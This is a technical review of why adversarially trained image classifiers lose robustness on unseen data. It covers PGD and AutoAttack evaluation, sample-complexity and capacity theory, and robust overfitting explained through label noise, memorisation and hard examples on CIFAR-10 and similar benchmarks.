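# Why adversarially trained networks lose robustness on unseen data, and the role of dispersed latent features

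## Adversarial training and the gap it leaves

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist small hostile changes to its inputs. During training, the program repeatedly attacks the classifier and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where an attacker can make a network mistake a cat for a truck by changing every pixel by an amount a person would hardly notice. Adversarially trained networks can resist such attacks almost perfectly on the images they learned from, but far less well on new images. Researchers call this difference the robust generalisation gap.

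An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a small fixed budget, so that the model errs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let $g$ be a classifier that assigns a score $g_k(x)$ to each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score, and let $x$ be an image that it correctly puts in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

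$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

Here $d(x,z)$ is a distance, $\epsilon$ is the budget, and the last condition keeps $z$ a valid image.

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the network receives it as 3,072 numbers, which start as brightness levels from 0 to 255. The standard attack budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. An attacker may therefore change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction.

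This budget is an imperfect proxy for whether an attacked image still looks the same to a person. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people also misclassified many of the attacked images that a state-of-the-art robust network had got wrong. Some of the errors that the best networks still make are therefore ones a person would make too.

### The objective, the attack and the training loop

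Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

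The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the network on data from $\mathcal{D}$.

In practice, training approximates this objective in two ways. The full data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is unavailable, so training replaces the expectation with an average over a finite training set, and robustness on that set can be higher than on unseen data. The inner maximum also can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack to approximate it.

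The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big).$$

If a pixel's red value is originally 120 and the budget is 8 levels, the attack can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient of the loss with respect to this value is +0.003, which means that a brighter red would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with a step size $\alpha$ of 2 it moves the value up to 127. If the next gradient is only +0.0001, the value still moves up by 2, to 129, and the projection (the clip in the formula) brings it back to 128. If the following gradient is negative, the value drops to 126. Ignoring the gradient's size makes sense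 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget because each value has its own limit, so moving one value less doesn't let the attacker move another more. The attack needs several steps because the other 3,071 values move at the same time, which changes the gradient everywhere. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

To test whether PGD gets near the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at almost the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

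This is one round of adversarial training, with the CIFAR-10 settings from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). The program takes a batch of 128 training images and, holding the weights fixed, runs ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image. It then feeds the attacked images through the network with their correct labels and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the average loss. It discards the attacked images and attacks the originals afresh the next time they come up, because the weights have changed by then. The ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes to each update, so a run takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

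The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack maximises it exactly. With neural networks, the loss is usually not smooth and the attack usually finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this but reported that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

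### How to measure the gap, and how large it is

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and robust error is the remainder. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines robust classification error more strictly, as the probability that any misclassified point exists within the budget around a random input. A real attack can miss such points, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

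The robust generalisation gap has a version in loss and a version in accuracy. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Robust Generalization with Shift Consistency Regularization*, write the loss version in terms of latent features. These are the vector $f_\theta(x)$ that the network computes for an input at its last hidden layer, just before the final layer turns it into class scores. With $l$ for the loss as a function of that vector, and $x^{adv}$ for the attacked version of $x$, the gap is

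$$\mathrm{RGE} = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[l(f_\theta(x^{adv}), y)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f_\theta(x_i^{adv}), y_i) \Big| ,$$

the expected loss on attacked data minus the average loss on the $n$ attacked training examples. The same expression with clean inputs gives the ordinary generalisation gap. The accuracy version is simpler: robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set.

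Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for the loss version and run their experiments on the accuracy version, reasoning that the two agree to some degree. But test loss can rise while test accuracy stays the same, as happens when a network grows more confident in its mistakes.

Tian and Mao (2023) report in *On Robust Overfitting* that an adversarially trained network with almost no robust error on the CIFAR-10 training set can have 44.19% robust error on the test set. By comparison, a network trained only on clean images to near-zero training error has a test error of about 4%.

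A Wide ResNet (a common image-classification network) that Rice and colleagues trained to the end did worse than 44.19%, finishing at 51.4%. Schmidt and colleagues had found much the same earlier. Their network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely even under attack, but on the test set its accuracy was about 87% on clean images and only 47% under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data.

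A network that fails equally often on the training and test sets has no gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a network is robust. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a gap of 1.72% for its method on one CIFAR-10 network, but that figure is meaningful only alongside the network's robust accuracy on the test set.

### Two things the gap is not

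The literature often conflates the gap with robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy while robust training accuracy keeps rising. The gap is a difference in one network's robust accuracy between two sets of data, while robust overfitting is a change on the same test data over one training run. Tian and Mao use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap itself. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats the two as closely related but distinct, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the narrower and more common definition, in which robust test accuracy peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate and then drops.

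In one training run by Rice and colleagues, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% before rising to 51.4% by the end. Early stopping at the low point would have avoided the whole increase, but the network would still have misclassified more than four in ten attacked test images.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. This is a separate loss, measured by comparing two differently trained networks with no attacker present. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop across RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255 average 87.49% on clean images, 7.59 points below ordinary networks of matching architecture. More than half of these comparisons use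 a related architecture rather than the identical one, but the exact matches alone give a similar drop of 7.92 points. The most robust model on the list reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

Clean and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions during a training run. In an experiment by Rice and colleagues, a network's robust test accuracy fell 8.2 points from its peak by the end of training, while its clean test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Tracking only the clean test error would not have revealed the drop in robustness.

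### Why the attack matters

A robust accuracy is close to meaningless unless the attack is specified. Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network against several attacks, each with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When the attacker had no access to the network and built the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. The gap also depends on the attack, because it is the difference between two robust accuracies.

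Some networks also defeat gradient attacks without being robust, a property called gradient masking. One cause lies in the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss and the one that PGD normally tries to raise. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability the network derives from it, and $y$ is the correct class. If the network is so sure of itself that $p_y$ rounds to 1, every term vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to bring this about, and it changes none of the network's decisions.

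Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 41.16% under an attack with a different loss. Gradient masking can also distort the measured gap between training and test robustness. A network tends to be most confident on the images it trained on, so a cross-entropy attack may stall more often on those than on test images, which would make the measured gap too wide.

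Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures harder to miss. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for a particular defence:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with momentum and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found.
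- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. For a wrong class $t$ this is $-(z_y - z_t)\,/\,\big(z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})\big)$, where $\pi$ ranks the classes by score. Rescaling the scores leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the weakness just described. The attack tries nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
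- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary to a chosen wrong class, instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It proposes random changes, watches the network's scores and keeps what helps, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Combining different attacks helps: one defence kept 79.28% accuracy under FAB and 20.44% under Square Attack, but the combined figure was 18.50%, lower than for any single attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points. Feature scattering, the training method used in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fell from 60.6% to 36.64%. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04%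 to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own model.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench uses it to rank models. Studies of what causes the gap mostly use weaker attacks. Tian and Mao measure the gap on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and Zhang and colleagues with twenty-step PGD and a twenty-step attack that uses a different loss. These attacks are reasonable for a plainly trained network but risky where gradient masking is possible.

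## Limits set by data and model capacity

Several explanations attribute the gap to limits in the data or the model's capacity. A finite training set may contain too little information to determine a robust classifier, or a network of practical size may be unable to represent one. If either is true, better attacks and training loops can narrow the gap but not close it.

### How many examples robustness takes

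Schmidt and colleagues made the argument about data precise with a model simple enough to solve. It has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The positive and negative classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but a classifier that adds up all $d$ coordinates can still tell the classes apart.

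The learner doesn't know $\mu$. It flips the sign of the negative training examples, averages all $n$ examples to get a weight vector $w$, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for any $d$, a single training example is enough to achieve a clean error of at most 1% with high probability.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights $w$. On a clean input, the errors in $w$ mostly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it. The attacker picks the sign of each change, so every error in $w$ helps the attack.

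With $w$ scaled to length 1, a clean input scores about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$ on average for its own class, and an attacker can reduce that score by about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt d$. The average score exceeds this reduction once $n$ passes roughly $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed for robustness does too.

CIFAR-10 images have $d = 3072$. Suppose every entry of $\mu$ is 1, the noise level is 4.8 and the budget is 0.25, a quarter of the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either mean. Working through the formulas gives these error rates on new inputs:

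| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 5% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The linear classifier built from one example scores about 272 on that example, and the attacker can lower that score by only 11. Its robust accuracy is therefore 100% on the training set, but it is 52% on new data, so a 48-point gap can occur even without a neural network.

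With a hundred times as many coordinates and the noise scaled up to match, a classifier trained on one example still has a clean error of about 1%. But the attacker now defeats it on nearly every new input, and it takes 18 examples to bring robust error below 1%.

All these figures concern one learner, the sample average. Schmidt and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every possible learner: if $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. The proof draws $\mu$ at random. The best estimate of $\mu$ from the training examples is a shrunken average of them, $m$. Given only those examples, a new positive input is distributed around $m$ and a new negative one around $-m$, with the same spread. If every entry of $m$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from the positives and add it to the negatives. The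 two classes then have identical distributions, and any classifier is wrong half the time. This attack depends only on the training data, so it works against every learner.

The bound describes growth with dimension but gives little information about any particular size. With the constants from the proof, it is less than one example in the case above, so it doesn't rule out a better learner there.

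The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example suffices even under attack. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. These results fit the small gap on MNIST and the large one on CIFAR-10.

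Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took far more images than reaching it on clean inputs for all three datasets. On SVHN, the only one large enough to show a plateau, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

These results don't establish how many training examples CIFAR-10 requires. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may be less noisy than the data in their model. The lower bound also applies only to learners that must work for nearly any $\mu$, whereas a network architecture suited to photographs already builds in some information about the solution.

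### How large a network must be

More data wouldn't help a network that is too small to represent a robust classifier. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how many parameters such a classifier needs. They assume that every point of one class is more than twice the perturbation budget from every point of the other, which tends to be true of real image sets. Under this assumption, assigning each input to the nearer class gives a perfectly robust classifier.

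If the classes are separated by more than four times the attack budget, a network with about $nd$ parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors, can classify all $n$ training points correctly under any allowed attack, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. But achieving low robust error on unseen data can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even when a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

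The proof is easiest to picture in two dimensions. Points are spaced evenly along a horizontal line, more than twice the attacker's perturbation budget apart, and each is shifted slightly above the line if it belongs to one class or below if it belongs to the other. Without an attacker, the line separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can push any point back onto the line, which removes the only simple clue to its class. A robust classifier therefore has to assign the correct label to each position along the line, and those labels can follow any pattern.

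In $d$ dimensions the row of points becomes a grid with $K^{d-1}$ positions, where $K$ is the number of positions along each axis. At CIFAR-10's dimension and the usual budget of 8/255, $K$ is 15, so the grid has $15^{3071}$ positions, a number with 3,612 digits. The VC dimension of a family of networks, which is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. Some labelling of the grid is therefore impossible to fit with any network of less than exponential size. Even if the networks could mislabel 10% of the grid, their VC dimension would still have to be at least 5% of the number of positions.

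Li and colleagues conjecture that this limit, rather than a weakness in current algorithms, explains the robust test errors seen in practice. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it shows only that some labelings are hard. Those labelings look like random labels assigned to points on a grid, whereas it is usually not by chance that neighbouring photographs share a label.

Li and colleagues partly address this by considering data that lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension $k$. The required network size then grows exponentially in roughly $k$ instead of $d$, and they prove that exponential growth can't be avoided in the worst case. One estimate puts $k$ near 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, so the required network could be far smaller than a bound exponential in $d$ suggests.

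Progress on CIFAR-10 also counts against the view that the theorem describes today's gap. Schmidt and colleagues' network reached 47% robust test accuracy, while the leading model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% against a stronger attack. Whatever held the earlier network at 47% therefore doesn't limit all networks of feasible size.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that ordinary training fits simple features first and neglects complex robust ones, so robustness can be poor when the attacked data are harder to fit than the clean data. This helps explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable to attacks, but not why a gap between training and test robustness remains after adversarial training, which does fit the attacked training images.

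### The law of robustness

A third line of theory concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, so a small $L$ guarantees that small attacks have small effects. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" for well-behaved data distributions. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisily labeled, $d$-dimensional examples with training error below the noise level, its $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this bound is about 4 for a model with 10 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, and it falls to 1 at around 154 million parameters.

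The law concerns fitting the training data smoothly and doesn't mention test error. Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robust generalisation as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) takes up. The setting is regression with squared loss, labels between $-1$ and $1$, and attacks that move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$. Let $s^2$ be the label noise, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the inputs can't predict, and let $\hat R$ be the model's average loss on clean training data. The first result is

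$$\text{robust gap} \;\ge\; s^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

The inequality follows from two bounds. No model can have an expected test loss below $s^2$, with or without an attacker. On the training data, an attack can move the output by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most the squared term. Suppose $s^2$ is 0.04 and the training loss without an attack is 0.01. With no attacker, the gap is guaranteed to be at least 0.03. If the attack can move the output by 0.05, the guaranteed gap falls to 0.0175, and at 0.1 it is zero.

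So the guaranteed gap is largest when there is no attack, and it comes entirely from fitting noise in the labels. In adversarially trained image classifiers, the gap is small on clean data and large under attack, which this inequality doesn't predict.

The paper then converts the gap into a lower bound on $L$. A gap can arise only if the class of functions is rich enough to fit random patterns, and for functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, that richness depends on $L$. Over the whole class, $L$ must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$, the same rate as in earlier work that made no assumption about the data distribution. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images ($n$) and 3,072 dimensions ($d$), $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004, and doubling the training set would barely change it.

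A second bound covers only functions whose robust loss has a mean square of at most $r$. Let $m$ be the amount by which the training loss falls below the noise, and let $D$ be the diameter of the input space. Without its constants, the bound is

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\Delta}{\rho\sqrt{s^2-m} + D\,n^{-1/d} + \rho\sqrt{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = m - n^{-1/d} - \sqrt{r/n}.$$

The paper's main finding is that the attack radius does affect the answer here. But the bound applies only when $\Delta$ is positive. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.9965, while $m$ can't exceed the label noise, which is at most 1. With the constants left out, $\Delta$ is positive only if the labels are almost entirely random and the model fits nearly all of them. The result connects two theories but gives no usable prediction for image classifiers of this kind.

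### What adversarial training does to clean error

Two further studies use the phrase "generalization gap" mainly for error on clean test data. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, start from the fact that a network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still do badly on clean test images. They split that test error into two parts. Let $f_T$ be the network trained on training set $T$, and let $\bar f$ be the average prediction over many such sets. Then

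$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f_T(x)\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T(x) - \bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over different training sets, and variance is how much the predictions depend on which images were used for training. Yu and colleagues estimated both by training networks on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 data, with maximum perturbations from 0 to 20/255.

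Bias rose steadily with the training budget and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the budget at which the network could no longer fit all its attacked training images, defined as a robust training error above 2%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

On image data, variance rises and then falls as the allowed perturbation grows. This rules out a popular explanation, in which adversarial training draws a small box around each training point and the network bends its boundary to avoid all the boxes. Larger boxes would force a more jagged boundary that depends more on where the points happen to lie, so variance should keep rising. It did in a two-dimensional toy problem with 20 training points, but in a 20-dimensional version it rose and then fell. Variance also peaked in logistic regression on high-dimensional Gaussian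 data, so the pattern doesn't require a deep network.

The effect can occur without an attacker. Training on images with fresh random noise in every batch produced the same curves, but adding noise once before training did not.

When Yu and colleagues measured the error on attacked test images instead, bias was still much larger than variance. But the curves changed shape, and against strong test attacks both bias and variance fell as the training budget grew. The rise in bias they found for clean accuracy therefore doesn't carry over to robust accuracy.

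More data can reduce even a large bias, because bias is the error of an average over networks trained on sets of one particular size and can change with that size. Extra unlabelled images lowered bias on both clean and attacked inputs. Widening the network helped much less, and beyond a certain width, bias on clean inputs fell only slightly. This gives little support to the idea that moderately larger networks would solve the problem, although it can't be used to test a theorem about exponentially large ones.

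Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, define the "cross generalization gap" as an adversarially trained classifier's loss on clean test data minus a normally trained classifier's loss on the same data. This measure doesn't use training loss or test loss under attack.

The analysis uses a Gaussian model like that of Schmidt and colleagues, with a linear loss and a cap on the size of each weight. The normal classifier gives every coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as that coordinate's average in the training data. The robust classifier does the same only where the average is larger in magnitude than the attack budget. It ignores the other coordinates because an attacker could cancel them.

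With very few examples, the averages are mostly noise, so neither classifier gains much from them and the gap is small. As data accumulate, the averages settle near their true values. If the true values are below the budget, the normal classifier learns to use those coordinates and the robust one learns to ignore them, so the gap keeps widening towards a positive limit. If the true values are above the budget, the gap widens at first and then shrinks to zero. The widening can last a long time when the budget is close to the true value. With a true value of 1 and a noise level of 2, Chen and colleagues' bound guarantees that it lasts for at least the first 5 examples at a budget of 0.5 and at least the first 23 at a budget of 0.95.

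This doesn't contradict the finding that robustness needs more data. More examples can improve the robust classifier under attack while improving the normal classifier faster on clean inputs. The case in which the gap never closes is extreme, because the budget exceeds the signal in every coordinate. An attacker can then make the two classes identical, so no classifier can be robust however much data it has. Standard image benchmarks use budgets well below that point.

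### Why fixed limits don't explain late losses

Schmidt and colleagues give the most convincing reason to expect a gap between robustness on training data and on unseen data. A network can be large enough to fit every attacked training image even when there are too few images to determine a classifier that resists attacks on new ones. Their subsampling experiments on real data support this. The capacity results show that fitting attacked training data can be far easier than being robust on new data, but they don't show that capacity limits current networks.

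The limits set by data and model capacity stay the same throughout a training run, because the number of images, their dimension and the size of the network don't change. In the run by Rice and colleagues, the network reached a robust test error of 43.2% partway through, so these limits can't explain why the error then rose by 8.2 points.

The bias-variance results don't explain the loss of robustness late in training. Yu and colleagues found that stopping early lowers variance and slightly raises bias, but they measured this on clean images. Clean test error didn't get worse in Rice and colleagues' run, so the cause of the late loss must be something that doesn't show up in clean error.

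One quantity in these theories that changes during training is the guaranteed gap in the inequality from *Does Order Matter*. It widens as the training loss falls further below the label noise, provided that $L$ doesn't grow. But the gap can widen while test loss stays the same, so the inequality doesn't explain why robust test accuracy falls.

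## Why test robustness falls late in training

In the run by Rice and colleagues, the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, after 100 epochs and again after 150. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Robust test error dropped suddenly just after the first cut, but soon began to rise while robust training error kept falling.

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

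| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The final ImageNet figure is the least certain, because the error swung by about nine points between epochs. Rice and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 44.1% to 50.6%, with TRADES. This variant of adversarial training fits clean images and penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions.

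Robust test error still rose under smoother learning rate schedules, only more gradually, so the sudden cut in the learning rate isn't the whole cause. The smoother schedules also had a worse best error. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best and at the end of training, but they also lost robustness late in training.

### Memorising labels that no longer fit

One explanation is that the network memorises labels that are too confident for attacked images. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which put 100% on the correct class. An attack can make an image near the boundary between two classes ambiguous, but its label still puts 100% on one class. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that the network fits the easier images first and memorises these hard cases late, which makes it less robust on new images.

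One experiment tested whether networks can memorise attacked images by replacing the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so the network had enough capacity to memorise them. Standard PGD training failed, apparently because its gradients were too unstable, but it succeeded when it started with clean images and phased in the attack.

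Two observations support their explanation. Robust test accuracy didn't fall late in training when the attack budget was small. Also, two networks trained from different random starts did badly on much the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses, so an image's difficulty seems to be a property of the data.

They also tried temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it. Without the penalty, a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the Wide ResNet, ended training with robust accuracy 7.72 points below its best under ten-step PGD and 5.90 points below under AutoAttack. With the penalty, the drops were 0.96 and 0.97 points. But the penalty restrains confidence on every image, whether or not its label is misleading, so its success doesn't show that bad labels cause the drop.

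Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace the bad labels to the attack itself. Suppose a clean image is certainly a cat, but its attacked version has only a 90% chance of being a cat. Training labels every such image a cat, which amounts to getting 10% of the labels wrong. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, the share of wrong labels $p_e$ among $N$ attacked training images satisfies

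$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\beta}} .$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image's label is right. $L$ limits how fast the true class probabilities change with the input, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are their smallest and largest curvatures. If every clean image has an unmistakable class, $q$ is 1, the first term vanishes and the bound no longer guarantees any label noise. The theorem therefore covers only data that are somewhat ambiguous before any attack, which excludes the cat example.

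Their experiment is more persuasive. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on those fixed images in the ordinary way. The network overfitted markedly when the attack budget was 16/255, twice the usual one. Random Gaussian noise didn't cause overfitting even at 80/255. So training on attacked images can cause overfitting even when the attack never adapts to the network. Tian and Mao later extended this design to attacks from successive stages of training.

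Incorrect training labels might also explain why clean error stays flat while robust error rises. In an MNIST experiment in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), error under PGD attacks rose sharply as more training images were given random labels, while clean test error grew much more slowly.

### Hard examples or easy ones

If memorising hard images makes test robustness fall, leaving them out should prevent the fall. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. They then trained networks on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random images or the 10,000 hardest. Robust test error never began to rise with the easiest images, but it did with the random ones, and the hardest images caused the worst overfitting.

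During training on the full set, the loss on the hardest groups of images fell fastest late in the run, as robust test error was rising. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which fits the memorisation account. But the easiest images in each class look very alike, so the groups differ in variety as well as difficulty.

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed training examples according to their current loss and came to the opposite conclusion. Robust test accuracy still fell when they removed high-loss examples at epoch 100, but not when they removed low-loss examples from the start of training. They argue that some attacked images become too easy as the network grows more robust, and that fitting these images does harm.

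The two findings can be partly reconciled, because an image's loss changes during training. Yu, Han and colleagues separated the examples that had a low loss before epoch 100 from those that reached a low loss only later, and found that the second group caused most of the fall in test robustness. Images in that group were harder for the network at epoch 100, so they may well belong to the groups that Liu and colleagues saw the network fit late.

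They still disagree about the hardest images. If those were the main cause, removing high-loss examples at epoch 100 should have prevented the fall in robustness. But skipping an example whenever its loss is low limits how closely the network can fit it, whatever kind of image it is, so that experiment is better evidence that close fitting does harm than that easy images do.

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, combined a remedy from each side. One was temporal ensembling. The other shifts the weights during training so as to raise the loss on low-loss examples. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD:

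| Training method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.64% | 45.06% |
| With temporal ensembling | 55.69% | 54.15% |
| With weight perturbation on low-loss examples | 58.16% | 57.46% |
| With both | 58.48% | 57.71% |

Using both remedies gained only about 0.3 points over weight perturbation alone. Their benefits should roughly add up if they acted on separate causes, so the small gain suggests that they limit the same process.

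The timing of the temporal ensembling penalty also matters. The penalty didn't help at all in Hameed and Buesser's SVHN experiment, where robust accuracy still fell from 53.21% to 44.24%. They explain that the network had fitted the training images confidently before the penalty switched on. Dong, Xu and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on a different schedule, and robust accuracy on SVHN fell by only 0.69 points.

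### Overconfidence on attacked images

As a network fits its attacked training images, it also becomes surer of its answers on them. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, suggest that this certainty is itself harmful. Adversarial training attacks the current network, so if those attacks never leave it in doubt, it gets no practice with the doubtful inputs it will meet later. They define adversarial certainty as the variance of the network's class scores on an attacked image, averaged over images:

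$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\big(F_\theta(x_i^{adv})\big),$$

where $F_\theta$ gives the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. With three classes and scores of 4, 1 and 1, the variance is 2.

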